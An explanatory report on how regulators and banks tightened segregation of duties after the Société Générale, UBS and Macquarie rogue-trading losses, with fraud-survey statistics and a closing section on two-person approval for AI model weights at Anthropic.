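On 4 February 2008, French finance minister Christine Lagarde gave the prime minister a report on the Société Générale affair, according to the Assemblée nationale. The bank had announced its loss only 11 days earlier. The French Finance Ministry's *Rapport au Premier ministre concernant les enseignements à tirer des événements* (2008) relied on public information and what supervisors knew by 31 January, and the ministry warned that the conclusions might change. Lagarde told reporters that some of the bank's controls had failed and that "those that functioned were not always followed by appropriate modifications", CBS News reported.

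The ministry asked banks to close several gaps, all of which Kerviel had exploited. It noted that banks mostly watched traders' net positions, and asked them to watch the gross amounts more closely. It also wanted banks to record and analyse cancelled trades, to check every confirmation, including those for trades within the same group, and to have someone follow all of a trader's dealings together to spot unusual behaviour.

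The ministry called for rigorous independence between traders and control staff, but did not want to prevent moves from one job to the other like Kerviel's.

The Commission bancaire had inspected Société Générale 17 times in 2006 and 2007 and sent it recommendations about equity derivatives in March 2007, but this supervision had not prevented Kerviel's losses. The most it could fine a large bank was €5 million, about 0.1 per cent of what Kerviel lost. The ministry considered this too little because a bank could save money by neglecting good controls and paying the fine. In July 2008 the Commission bancaire fined Société Générale €4 million.

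The ministry also proposed that banks tell their supervisor about serious breaches of internal rules even if no harm had resulted. A ministerial order of January 2009 amended Regulation 97-02 to cover internal fraud explicitly and to require reports of significant incidents. Another order replaced the regulation in November 2014 but kept this duty. Under the 2014 text, a fraud is significant if it produces a loss or a gain above 0.5 per cent of the bank's core capital. Counting gains was sensible because Kerviel's trades were €1.5 billion in profit at the end of 2007, though a bank can report only the fraud it has already noticed.

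### Questions from London, advice from FINRA

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) spoke informally to about 50 of the largest trading banks in London, then published its advice on 11 March 2008 in issue 25 of its newsletter, Market Watch (Mondo Visione, *UK's Financial Services Authority Publishes Commentary On Systems And Controls*, 2008). The issue contained 17 questions and recommendations, according to *FSA releases systems and controls questions on SG rogue trading incident*. For example, the FSA asked whether banks encouraged traders to take two-week holidays and separated them properly from the middle and back offices (as summarised by Bright Law). It also asked about suspense accounts, which hold items that staff cannot yet assign and which a trader can use much as Leeson used his error account.

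The FSA published a follow-up issue, Market Watch 29, after more informal visits. According to *FSA market watch letter focuses on market abuse controls*, it still saw work to do but found banks improving their controls in areas where they had identified gaps themselves: compulsory leave, access to computer systems, and cancelled or corrected trades.

In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms, collected practices from its members and published them in Regulatory Notice 08-18, *Sound Practices for Preventing and Detecting Unauthorized Proprietary Trading*. The notice describes required leave of typically ten consecutive trading days, with no physical or electronic access to the firm. FINRA had noticed that in a recent case the firm had such a policy, but the trader had not taken the full leave for several years. It therefore advised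 firms to treat repeated requests for exemption as a warning sign.

FINRA advised firms to revoke the old access of people who move from the back office to a trading desk, and to consider changing their monitoring to account for what those people know. Revoking access would have done little to stop Kerviel, who relied on knowing which checks ran and when. Changing the checks might have worked, but a bank can't practically redesign its month-end reconciliation every time someone changes jobs. FINRA also suggested an easier option, which is to review all of the new trader's activity in one place.

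Investment Executive reported that FINRA's notice also asked firms to investigate unusual patterns of cancellations and corrections, breaches of trading limits and unrealised profits on unsettled trades. Some firms had several managers for one employee, as Barings did, and FINRA urged them to make a specific manager responsible for each part of the business. It also warned firms against ignoring unauthorised trades that made money, because that encourages the trader to take more risks.

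### The European guidelines of 2010

The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) published the most detailed response, *Guidelines on the management of operational risk in market-related activities*, on 12 October 2010. It contains 17 principles, with more specific advice under each. Operational risk is the risk of loss from people, processes, systems or outside events, rather than from a fall in the market or a borrower's default.

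CEBS kept the older rule that different people should handle conflicting steps of a trade. It added practical advice, for example that traders should not have access to the back office's computers, printers and documents when back-office staff are out. It also wanted banks to pay control staff for doing their own jobs well, regardless of the trading desk's results.

CEBS recognised that a bank can split its control staff into too many teams. Staff who sit close to one trading business may understand it better, but they may also develop questionable habits in handling confirmations and margin. A single larger department can see more of a trader's activity, if someone is clearly responsible for each check. CEBS left the choice to banks. At Société Générale, where different teams handled different alerts, the larger department would probably have been better.

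**Confirmation.** Control staff should confirm every market trade with control staff at the other firm, including trades that will cancel each other out. This would have ruled out the excuse Rusnak gave at Allfirst. If the paperwork will take time, CEBS suggests that the two control departments establish by telephone that the trade exists. Exceptions should be rare, and the bank should define and document them. Trades within the group need the same certainty, and where they involve no margin, staff should compare both sides every day. Kerviel had relied on trades with ClickOptions being compared only monthly.

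Staff should include cancelled and amended trades in their daily and monthly analysis of a desk's profit and loss, and ask whether the profit is plausible given what the desk is allowed to trade and how the market has moved. A trader can still cancel a fictitious trade before anyone confirms it, but the cancellation then appears in a report that someone reads. CEBS warned that checking only once a month could needlessly delay discovery.

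**Gross positions.** In addition to the usual net limits, CEBS wanted limits on the nominal, or gross, value of positions, which is the full value of the contracts before purchases and sales offset each other. The trader in the earlier futures example bought 300 contracts and invented a sale of 200. The false sale kept his net position at his limit of 100 but raised his gross position from 300 to 500, further over any sensible gross limit. A fictitious position large enough to offset Kerviel's €49 billion bet would have brought his gross total to nearly €100 billion.

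Gross limits are harder to set for an arbitrage desk, which may legitimately hold very large offsetting positions. CEBS therefore suggested setting them separately by trader, book, product and portfolio. A limit also achieves nothing if staff accept the desk's own explanation for exceeding it. Société Générale's staff had already questioned account balances that swung by more than €50 billion, but let the matter drop.

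Banks should decide in advance which events staff must report to senior managers, including potential losses. Staff should also pass on concerns from exchanges, brokers and custodians, and make sure someone investigates them thoroughly. Inquiries about errors, claims and settlement should go to people independent of trading. If Société Générale had followed this advice in November 2007, someone outside Kerviel's desk would have had to find out whether his answers to Eurex were true.

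**Leave and job changes.** CEBS described it as good practice to spend two consecutive weeks away from trading, without access from mobile devices. It also asked for suitable controls when someone moves between the front, middle and back offices or the IT department, but gave less detail than FINRA.

Thirteen organisations responded to the first draft. Most accepted the principles, but some found the detail too prescriptive. In CEBS's *Feedback statement on the consultation paper on the management of operational risks* (2010), the committee agreed to ask banks to "provide for" segregation of duties rather than guarantee it. It also accepted that a trader could take a "desk holiday", coming to work without access to the front-office systems. This avoids conflicts with national laws on leave, but it is weaker than a real absence because the trader can still give colleagues instructions, as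 Leeson did.

CEBS kept its main demand that control staff be able to challenge traders. MFSA's *Principles for the Management of Operational Risk in Market-Related Activities* (2018), the Maltese regulator's version of the principles, says that control staff need "the appropriate understanding, skill, authority and incentive to provide an effective challenge". The junior staff at Société Générale lacked these qualities, which an examiner will find harder to verify than an organisation chart.

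### Later rules, up to 2025

Germany's supervisor, BaFin, sets out some of the firmest versions of these duties in its minimum requirements for risk management (MaRisk). The 2023 text requires a bank to hand each trader's positions to a colleague for at least ten consecutive trading days a year and to keep the absent trader from accessing them. Staff outside trading must take the lead in resolving discrepancies and escalate any they cannot plausibly explain. This last rule is stricter than the Federal Reserve's older guidance, which let traders resolve small differences themselves.

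MaRisk also covers job changes, but mainly moves from trading into control departments, the opposite of Kerviel's. A trader who makes this move must wait for a suitable period before doing work that would involve checking their own trades.

The Basel Committee's 2021 principles for operational risk cover the whole bank, so they say less about trading. They warn that someone with conflicting duties can hide losses unless the bank uses dual controls or another safeguard, and list regular reconciliation and two-week absences among the expected controls. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which replaced CEBS in 2011, also covers the whole bank in its 2021 guidelines on internal governance. It asks banks to assign conflicting activities to different people and to let the heads of control functions report directly to the board.

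The newest text on rogue trading is an industry statement of good practice. The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), which its member firms fund, published the final version on 9 October 2025, 17 years after the Kerviel case, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSMB statement of good practice on unauthorised trading frameworks* (2025). Regulators had mostly given banks their detailed criticism privately, so standards had developed unevenly. FMSB quoted Alison Higgins of Standard Chartered, who led the work, as saying that firms commonly had many of the necessary components but "few firms dealt with them comprehensively".

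FMSB's July 2025 draft, *Unauthorised trading frameworks*, defines segregation of duties more broadly than the rules of the 1990s did. Under the draft, people who commit the firm to trades must not "perform or adversely influence" later steps such as confirmation, reconciliation and payment. Rusnak would have broken this rule by supplying Allfirst's exchange rates.

The draft also distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks. A hard block stops the trade unless a more senior person releases it. A soft block is usually a warning that the trader can acknowledge before continuing, and FMSB does not count it as a control. If traders keep clicking past the warnings, the firm should find out why.

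FMSB's most useful addition is to ask firms to combine, where practicable, the figures on each trader from risk, compliance, product control and the middle office, because each alert may look minor on its own. The inspectors at Société Générale compiled such a record for Kerviel only after the loss, and it contained 74 alerts. FMSB also suggests that firms simulate unauthorised trades to see whether their controls catch them. This tests how staff respond to an alert, which a review of written procedures cannot do.

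### The three lines of defence

Many banks assign these duties using the three lines of defence model. The business that takes a risk, including its managers, forms the first line. Risk and compliance departments form the second line, which sets limits and challenges the business. Internal auditors form the third line and test whether the other two are doing their work. The Basel Committee's 2021 principles and the EBA's governance guidelines both use versions of the model. The lines do not match the front, middle and back offices exactly. FMSB, for example, places control staff in both the first and second lines.

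Critics object that when three groups share a risk, each can assume that another is watching it. Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards agreed in its 2013 report, *Changing Banking for Good*, concluding that the model had given banks a misplaced sense of security, blurred responsibilities and diluted accountability, while control staff lacked the status to challenge traders. The Société Générale case supports this criticism, because several departments questioned Kerviel but nobody connected their queries.

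Defenders of the three lines of defence model blame the way banks applied it. The Institute of Internal Auditors revised the model in 2020, dropping "defence" from the name and presenting the lines as roles that people must coordinate, instead of fixed departments. FMSB's draft defines responsibility more clearly, giving the heads of the trading businesses ultimate accountability for the controls on unauthorised trading and asking the second line to review and challenge those controls independently.

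That answers the complaint that nobody is in charge, but it creates a conflict of interest, since the heads of trading also benefit from the profits. At Allfirst, the treasurer was clearly responsible for both trading and controls, and he let the controls weaken. FMSB's arrangement can work only if the second line can overrule the head of trading, or reach someone who can. The draft does require a way for employees to raise concerns outside their chain of command.

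When banks asked the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) to arrange its 2010 guidelines around the three lines of defence, it declined and referred them to its broader work on governance.

### Which duties are binding

| Text | Legal status | What a bank risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| French order, 2014 | binding | a fine or other penalty from the supervisor |
| MaRisk, Germany | the supervisor's reading of duties in the Banking Act | orders and penalties under the Act |
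| CEBS guidelines, 2010 | guidance that national supervisors adopt or explain why not | criticism in the supervisor's regular review, or action under national law |
| Basel principles, 2021 | international standard without legal force | nothing directly, but supervisors apply it through national rules |
| FINRA Notice 08-18 | guidance | action for false records or poor supervision, which binding rules already cover |
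| FMSB statement, 2025 | voluntary good practice | no presumption that it broke any rule |

CEBS told the banks that its guidelines are "neither directives nor regulations", but they still apply. Asked about a different set of CEBS guidelines, the EBA said that they remain applicable "unless expressly repealed". Someone asked about the 2010 trading guidelines in October 2023, and the EBA rejected the question in April 2024 because it had already answered it.

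A bank that skips confirmations recommended in guidance has not necessarily broken the law, but if a trader then hides a loss, the supervisor can use the omission as evidence that the bank failed in its general duty to maintain sound controls. Under the European Union's 2013 directive on bank supervision, authorities can fine a bank up to 10 per cent of its annual net turnover, and individuals up to €5 million, for failing to have the required governance arrangements. For a large bank, the 10 per cent limit is far higher than the €5 million maximum of 2008.

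Britain went furthest in making senior managers personally responsible. Since March 2016, each senior manager at a bank has had a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager for not taking the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. The original law required managers to prove that they had taken such steps, but Parliament moved the burden of proof to the regulator in May 2016. Senior managers whose reckless decisions cause a bank to fail commit a separate criminal offence, punishable by up to seven years in prison. A 2024 amendment to the European Union's banking directive, which member states had to apply from January 2026, also requires banks to write down the duties of each senior manager.

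These statements address the confusion at Barings, where each of Leeson's bosses thought another was supervising him. They may help less with the problem at Société Générale, where Kerviel's manager knew he was responsible for the desk and checked its net position every day. A manager who fears a personal penalty has a reason to look further, but also a reason to collect signed checklists as proof of reasonable steps. Like the daily check, those checklists could be easy to complete without questioning the trader.

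## UBS, Macquarie and the evidence on how well separation works

The Swiss bank UBS reviewed its defences against rogue traders in July 2008, six months after Société Générale announced its loss, and again in 2010. In September 2011 it lost $2.3 billion to a trader in London. The Australian bank Macquarie knew by early 2020 that some of its controls on unauthorised trading were weak. That June a junior trader in its London branch began to exploit them, costing the bank $57.8 million.

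UBS and Macquarie both had separate staff to reconcile trades and verify profits. These cases show in detail how such staff can fail, but it is much harder to measure how often they succeed.

### Two reviews at UBS

The 2008 review drew on questions that Britain's FSA had sent to banks after the Kerviel case. UBS's operational risk staff concluded that nobody could prevent unauthorised trading entirely, but they found no weakness that a trader could exploit systematically over a long period. According to the FSA's *Final Notice* (2012), they did find that reports of cancelled and amended trades did not help anyone spot unusual patterns, that supervisors lacked useful information about their desks, and that control staff did not challenge traders enough. They also suggested a separate review of the desk that traded exchange-traded funds (ETFs), because that business was more complex. ETFs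 are funds that trade on an exchange and usually follow an index.

The FSA saw these findings and was satisfied with the bank's plans to act on them.

In December 2010 the same department checked progress. UBS had installed a computer system that sent supervisors reports and alerts, and had tried, through communication and training, to make control staff more willing to challenge traders. The department dropped the idea of an ETF review because internal auditors had recently covered the desk. But in June 2010 the auditors had found that supervisors did not always receive the reports they needed. They graded this as a medium risk, so the board's committees were not told about it, and the auditors could close the matter by reviewing documents without testing the fix.

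The 2010 follow-up seems mostly to have established that UBS had done what it promised. A more useful question would have been whether any supervisor had used the new system to catch anything. By then Kweku Adoboli, a trader on the ETF desk, had been hiding unauthorised trades for two years, though on a much smaller scale than in 2011.

### How Adoboli hid his positions

The ETF desk traded shares and futures, and could also bet with the bank's own money. In 2011 its limit was a net position of $50 million overnight and $100 million during the day. Adoboli bet far more than these limits, mainly on index futures, and entered fictitious trades that seemed to offset his real ones. Investigators whom UBS hired at the request of the British and Swiss regulators described how he did it.

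Adoboli used one-sided internal trades. UBS's system let a trader enter the other party as "internal", without naming a desk or creating the matching entry on its books. He could therefore record internal sales to offset his real purchases, although no other desk had bought anything.

He also delayed entering real trades in the front office's risk system, although they reached the system that settled futures. This let him manipulate the profit or loss that the desk reported in the meantime.

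Finally, he invented ETF trades with outside parties, some with deferred settlement. Nobody expected to exchange cash for shares until the settlement date, so it was easier to overlook that the other party did not exist. He also entered false prices. UBS had no automatic filter for prices far from the market or for unusually large trades, and changing a price in the risk system did not change it in the system that captured the deal.

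Kerviel had used distant dates and trades within the group in much the same way.

### What UBS's checkers did with the breaks

UBS's Operations division, which confirmed and reconciled trades, was separate from the trading desk. But its staff saw their job as helping traders clear breaks, and generally accepted the traders' explanations. Some middle-office staff hoped to become traders, which the investigators thought may have influenced their behaviour. The ETF desk was known for producing many breaks, so junior staff expected them and did not investigate further or tell their managers.

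The reconciliations worked, and two of them showed that Adoboli's internal futures had no counterparty. One such trade appeared in the daily list of exceptions from mid-July until he reversed it in August. A junior employee accepted his explanation, and Operations cleared the discrepancy without informing product control.

On 19 August the desk's supervisor also learned of the one-sided trades. Adoboli said he was building a position for an ETF provider, had been too busy to book the ETFs, and had entered internal futures in their place to keep the desk's risk figures correct. His managers told him in writing that this was unacceptable but did not properly investigate, although a call to the ETF provider would have tested his story.

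The reports of cancelled, amended and late trades did not help, because they went to the wrong people. In April 2011 UBS had moved the desk to a new division, under a supervisor in the United States, but the report on ETF trades still went to the previous supervisor in London. The report on futures did not work until 26 August, and then went only to the desk's own traders.

Product control could suspend part of a desk's profit or loss, leaving it out of the daily result while someone corrected a booking error or waited for a late price. In August 2011 Adoboli requested suspensions worth $1.6 billion, more than 20 times the desk's revenue of $73 million for the first half of the year. A junior product controller did not adequately challenge the requests or report them to a superior.

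That revenue was also odd, since the desk had made only $9 million in all of 2010. Managers had expected some growth because they had raised the desk's limits, but revenue grew several times faster than the limits. Neither the desk's managers nor product control asked for a detailed explanation. The desk also broke its limits four times between 23 June and 15 July. Once, the supervisor congratulated the traders on the day's profit while reminding them that they needed permission to exceed a limit.

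At the end of July, a balance sheet check found a break of 209 million Swiss francs on the desk. Staff did not formally ask Adoboli to explain it until 24 August. A risk committee then discussed it and decided that no money was at risk, and Adoboli cleared the break a week later. UBS discovered the unauthorised trading on 14 September, and the final loss was 46 times the desk's overnight limit.

In November 2012 a jury convicted Adoboli of two counts of fraud and acquitted him of four counts of false accounting. He received a seven-year sentence. The FSA fined UBS £29.7 million. The two sides settled, so no tribunal tested the FSA's findings, which relied heavily on an investigation that UBS had commissioned, though a bank has little reason to exaggerate its own failings.

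Every problem the reviewers listed in 2008 contributed to the loss, and more separation would not have fixed them. Even if UBS had moved Operations to another building and given it a different boss, staff who believed their job was to clear breaks for traders would probably have kept doing so.

### How Klein got around Macquarie's checks

Travis Klein joined Macquarie as a graduate in 2017 and later traded contracts linked to freight rates, iron ore, steel and coal in London. In June 2020, after mounting losses on freight, his supervisors told him to reduce his risk and take no new risk for two weeks. Few people traded these contracts, and he did not think he could reduce his risk within days, though he later accepted that he could have done so within weeks. He did not want to disappoint his supervisors, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) issued to him by the Financial Conduct Authority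 (FCA), one of the FSA's successors. On 17 June he began entering fictitious trades that made the risk appear lower. He thought he would need them for a day, but by 23 February 2022 he had recorded 426.

Two conversations with control staff just before this had helped him. On 3 June he asked product control how large a discrepancy had to be before they needed an explanation, and they told him $50,000. The threshold applied to the net effect of backdated trades. If one false trade added $2 million to his result and another removed $1.98 million, the net effect was $20,000, and the procedure did not require anyone to examine either trade.

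On 16 June a member of the operations team suggested in a chat that he could avoid breaks by giving a trade a future clearing date, if he knew the trade would reach the exchange later. This was probably innocent advice about real trades. But the daily reconciliation with the exchanges' records left out every trade with a future clearing date, and Macquarie had no other check on them.

For the first few weeks Klein mostly entered false trades with ordinary dates and cancelled them several days later. These appeared as breaks. In July 2020 the operations team discussed some of them with a supervisor, but nobody followed up. On 5 August the team noticed another trade that seemed to be missing from the exchange, and asked Klein to confirm it and have someone follow up with the broker. The team could have called the broker without involving him.

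By then Klein had changed his method. He gave the fictitious trades future clearing dates and kept moving the dates forward, so that the trades stayed out of the reconciliation. In May 2021 a supervisor asked why he had closed one trade 12 days after booking it, reopened it the next day and then given it a future date. Klein answered that he had cleared it from the reconciliation report. His answer largely described the scheme, but he faced no consequences.

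### A report that relied on a faulty check

Each time Klein moved a date, he created an amendment, and Macquarie emailed supervisors every week about cancelled, amended and backdated trades. Between June 2020 and December 2021, he was responsible for 9,269 of his desk's 13,311 such entries, or 70 per cent. Some came from legitimate trading, but a simple count by trader would still have singled him out.

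The spreadsheet attached to the email had thousands of lines, so supervisors relied on a summary table. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Macquarie, the table left out exchange-traded futures because the bank assumed the daily reconciliation covered them. The reconciliation did not cover trades with future clearing dates, so neither check caught Klein's fictitious trades. From May 2021 the spreadsheet included such futures, but the software automatically marked them as explained and the table still did not highlight them.

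A committee Macquarie set up to oversee these reports approved the exclusions in November 2020, although it had unanswered questions about the reconciliation it was relying on. It also met less often than its rules required. At least one member of the operations team knew by November 2021 that Klein was giving certain trades future clearing dates, but Klein continued for another three months.

### Prices and profits agreed with the trader

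Macquarie's valuation team was supposed to obtain market prices itself or test any that traders supplied. Some of its members accepted quotes from Klein, much as Allfirst had accepted exchange rates from Rusnak. Klein forwarded 73 quotes from brokers and falsified at least 46 of them. He changed the figures, sometimes along with the date, or deleted months of data. Macquarie lost $1.3 million when it closed his positions because the recorded prices differed from the actual ones.

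Product control was also willing to take Klein's word. On 23 November 2021 he cancelled a number of fictitious trades and entered 23 new ones, which produced more than $50 million in backdated amounts, a thousand times the threshold. Klein contacted product control first, blamed a wrong price and a wrong date, and asked them to leave $579,000 out of the day's result. After they did, their figure matched his own estimate of $272,000. He often settled such matters in private chats with junior staff, and sometimes had them email the wider team afterwards so that their colleagues saw only the agreed figure.

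A fixed threshold is reasonable, since product control cannot investigate every small difference. The bank made this one much easier to evade by telling the trader what it was and applying it to net amounts. A second threshold for gross amounts would have flagged the trades of 23 November.

### The repair project

Two outside reviews, completed in December 2019 and January 2020, had already recommended that Macquarie improve its controls on unauthorised trading. In February 2020 its internal auditors also reported that supervisors received no analysis of trends in amended trades. The bank included these findings in a programme called Project Papa, which began either before Klein booked his first fictitious trade or soon afterwards.

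Project Papa had few dedicated staff, and nobody had clearly defined its main objective or who could make decisions. Internal auditors did not start formally checking its work until September 2021, and they reported in January 2022. The FCA concluded that if Macquarie had carried out the relevant improvements properly, it would probably have caught Klein much earlier.

Macquarie also left the gap open while it planned a permanent fix. After the loss, it introduced a temporary process to monitor trades with deferred clearing dates. It could presumably have done this in 2020, since it knew about the flaw in the reconciliation before Klein began.

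Klein was caught through a mistake. On 23 February 2022 he closed a fictitious trade and reopened it the same day, which caused a limit breach in a routine risk report. Managers questioned him the next day, and he admitted what he had done and resigned. The FCA fined Macquarie £13 million and banned Klein from the industry. It would also have fined him £72,600, but he showed that he could not afford it. His admissions make this account better supported than most, although Macquarie, like UBS, settled before any hearing.

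### Unreviewed changes at Two Sigma

No trading loss on the scale of UBS's appears to have become public in 2025 or 2026. The closest penalty came in January 2025, when the hedge fund manager Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charges over secret changes to trading models. Two Sigma neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges* (2025).

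Two Sigma uses computers to trade on forecasts from mathematical models. At first, it kept the models' code in a secure file that only its engineers could update, so a researcher could not change a live model alone. But models also need parameters, the numbers that determine what the code does with its data. As the number of parameters grew, researchers began to store them in a database that they and other staff could edit freely (Global Trading, *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal*). The engineers still controlled the code, but anyone who could edit the database could change a model's forecasts. Employees warned that people could do this without review or approval, according to Morrison Foerster's (2025) summary of the case. The firm knew of the weakness by March 2019 but did not address it until August 2023.

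The SEC alleges that between November 2021 and August 2023 Jian Wu, who built models at Two Sigma, secretly altered at least 14 of them. He claimed the altered models produced new forecasts, but they effectively copied those of the firm's other models. As a result, the firm traded in ways it had not intended, and some clients lost at least $165 million, which the firm repaid. Prosecutors also indicted Wu, and the claims in both cases remain allegations. According to Foley & Lardner (2025), the indictment alleges that his inflated pay for one year was about $23 million, and that he made further changes to hide the earlier ones when the firm discovered the scheme.

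Two Sigma designed the system with a sound separation of duties. No one decided to remove it, but the firm lost it when the researchers moved the important numbers to a more convenient place, where the approval rule did not apply.

### Fraud surveys

People often use surveys to judge how common such failures are, because individual cases cannot show this. The largest survey is by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. In its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), investigators around the world described 2,402 frauds that people committed against their own employers, with a median loss of $104,000.

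The investigators named the main weakness behind each fraud. In 33 per cent of cases it was a lack of internal controls, in 19 per cent someone overrode the controls, and in 18 per cent managers failed to review the work. UBS and Macquarie do not quite fit these categories. Their controls existed and nobody overrode them, but staff accepted poor answers or the checks had gaps.

| Cases in the survey | Share of cases | Median loss |
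|---|---|---|
| one person acted alone | 51% | $55,000 |
| two people | 18% | $125,000 |
| three or more people | 31% | $324,000 |
| employer required leave or job rotation | 27% | $65,000 |
| employer did not | 73% | $128,000 |

The figures on collusion fit the theory that accomplices can defeat separation. About three quarters of the frauds by three or more people cost more than the typical fraud by one person. But the extra people may not have caused the larger losses. A big fraud may need more people to carry it out, and some kinds of fraud, such as bribery, always involve a second person. Investigators may also look harder for accomplices when more money is missing.

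The figures on leave give some support to the two-week absences that regulators recommend. Employers with mandatory leave or job rotation also found frauds sooner, after a median of 8 months instead of 12. But ACFE doesn't adjust for other differences between the two groups. Larger organisations are four times as likely as small ones to require leave or rotation, though size alone probably doesn't explain the gap, since median losses vary much less with size. Employers that enforce leave may also have better auditors and more attentive managers.

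The survey's figures for codes of conduct are a good reason for caution about all such comparisons. Employers with a code had a median loss 50 per cent lower than those without one, almost the same as the 49 per cent difference for leave and rotation. Since a code of conduct can't detect a missing payment, most of that difference probably comes from the kind of organisation that lacks a code, and some of the difference for leave and rotation may have a similar cause. ACFE usually describes controls as "associated with" lower losses, which is accurate, but at one point it says they reduced losses by more than a third.

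ACFE compared losses for 18 controls, but segregation of duties was not one of them, so the survey gives no direct estimate of how much separation helps. The cases are also mostly ordinary theft and corruption. The median loss among the 439 cases in banking and financial services was $100,000, and UBS lost 23,000 times as much. When ACFE calculates averages and totals, it also caps the largest 2.5 per cent of losses at a common value. This is sensible for describing a typical fraud, but it removes most of the information about a very large one.

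### Public loss data

ORX News, which collects reports of operational losses at financial firms, covers the very large cases. Its *Rogue trading costs Mitsubishi $320m* put that loss at the top of its list for September 2019. A trader at Petro-Diamond Singapore, a Mitsubishi subsidiary, had made unauthorised bets on crude oil since January and disguised them as hedges.

Other kinds of loss have topped more recent lists. ORX News's *HSBC hit with $400m external fraud loss* (2026) led with a fraud by outsiders, and its *EFG takes a bath for two decades of money laundering* (2026) led with a money-laundering case. These lists are weak evidence that banks have largely solved rogue trading. Banks may have improved, but large trading frauds were always rare, so a few quiet years would not be surprising even if nothing had changed. Klein's scheme lasted 20 months and Adoboli's nearly three years,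 so some current frauds would not be public yet. The data also come only from public sources, and a bank that catches a trader early may never announce it.

### Frauds that never happened

A survey of frauds leaves out people who considered stealing but decided that someone would catch them, and most attempts that a colleague stopped on the first day. Deterring fraud and stopping it early are the main benefits of separating duties, so leaving out these cases can make a useful control look harmful.

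Suppose each of 200 similar firms has one employee who would steal if it were easy, and half of the firms separate duties. At the 100 firms that do not, every such employee steals $50,000. At the other 100, 80 employees give up, and the remaining 20 recruit accomplices and steal $150,000 each. Separation has reduced the total loss from $5 million to $3 million and prevented four fifths of the frauds. But in a survey of the 120 frauds, the typical loss would be three times as high at the firms that separated duties.

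The bias can also go in the opposite direction, for example if well-managed firms both separate duties and have fewer dishonest staff. ACFE also asked each investigator only for the largest fraud they had investigated since January 2024, so small frauds that a second employee caught quickly are the least likely to be included.

Undiscovered frauds are missing too. In *Insidere i banker hjælper kriminelle*, Hansen (2026) reported a survey by the Danish newspaper Jyllands-Posten in which only one bank said it had had problems with insiders who help criminals. Experts were surprised, because they see such insiders everywhere. The other banks may have had no such insiders, failed to find them, or preferred not to tell a newspaper, so a clean record could reflect either very good controls or very bad ones.

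Detailed case reports are better evidence on some points than the statistics. At UBS and Macquarie, separate staff found several of the false trades, some within weeks, and investigators could trace what happened next. This is fairly strong evidence that separation can produce a warning and that a bank can fail to use it. These cases cannot show how many other traders the same staff stopped or deterred, because regulators write long reports only about the failures.

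A bank could estimate part of the missing number, its own detection rate, with the simulated trades that FMSB suggests. It could secretly enter 100 fictitious trades and count how many its staff refused to clear. The result would cover only the kinds of trade the bank thought to invent.

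## Two-person approval for model weights at AI developers, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publicly proposed two-person approval for AI developers in 2023 and announced in 2025 that its own staff needed such approval to access model weights. But it decided that its security standard would not cover the employees who have to follow this rule, namely those who could already reach the systems that process the weights or could request access to them.

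### From two keys to two employees

The idea of two-person approval dates back at least to 1975, when *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, listed eight principles for designing secure systems. One is separation of privilege, the principle that a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one. Different people can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. The paper's examples include bank safe-deposit boxes.

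Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) applied two-person approval to AI. Under the proposal, nobody has permanent access to critical systems. An employee who needs access asks a coworker for it, gives a business reason and receives it for a limited time. Anthropic wanted developers to do this for every system used to develop, train, host or deploy their most capable models. It noted that large technology companies already worked this way, partly to guard against their own staff, and argued that small AI companies could afford it too. It also suggested that governments require it of AI companies and cloud providers that want public contracts.

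Ending permanent access probably matters as much as requiring a second person's approval. If an engineer can always reach the weights, a thief with the engineer's password can too, without asking anyone. If access expires, the thief has to request it, which creates a record and gives a colleague a chance to object.

In October 2024, Anthropic described more specific plans on a page it still keeps (Anthropic, 2026). Employees would need a hardware security key, a justification and another employee's approval to access the weights, and would get only the permissions needed for the task. Engineers' changes to production code would also need review, because an engineer could otherwise bypass the approval process by altering a program that already had access to the weights. Researchers would get tools that let them work without handling the weights directly, and the security team would leave fake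 weights on the network as traps. Anthropic called these plans non-binding.

### RAND's five levels

In May 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights* by Sella Nevo and colleagues, which developers still use as a benchmark. The study describes 38 ways to attack a developer and five levels of security, each defined by the attackers it should stop. The third level should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, the fourth most ordinary operations by the leading state hacking agencies, and the fifth even those agencies' top-priority operations.

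Nevo and colleagues recommended that developers keep all copies of their weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and give fewer people authorised access. They also recommended a programme against insider threats and stronger barriers between a model's users and its weights.

Two-person approval depends on the first two of these steps. It does not protect a forgotten copy on another server. If hundreds of people request access every week, their colleagues will soon approve the requests without reading them.

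According to the copy in AGORA, a public database of AI policies, the October 2024 *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* listed the RAND study among the guidance Anthropic would follow where appropriate. Anthropic's 2026 policy still refers to RAND's levels.

### What Anthropic switched on in May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter protections that it called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. It had not established that the model needed them. But it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The aim of the security half of ASL-3 was to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". (The number in ASL-3 is Anthropic's own and does not correspond to RAND's third level.)

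Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the approval system. An employee who needs the weights authenticates with a physical security key and states a reason. A second person must authorise the request at the time the employee makes it. Access then expires automatically.

This was one of more than 100 new controls, and Anthropic described three others in some detail:

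- **Egress bandwidth limits** restrict how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are very large, a thief would need longer to copy them out, and unusual traffic could alert the security team. Anthropic called these limits preliminary and considered them its least conventional measure.
- **Change management** requires extra reviews for some changes to the code that handles weights and security. Engineers must sign their changes cryptographically, and a named team is responsible for each critical part.
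- **Software allow-lists** let only approved programs run on employees' computers, which blocks much ordinary malware.

To save time, Anthropic uses its AI model Claude for part of the second review of some routine code changes, especially those to less sensitive files.

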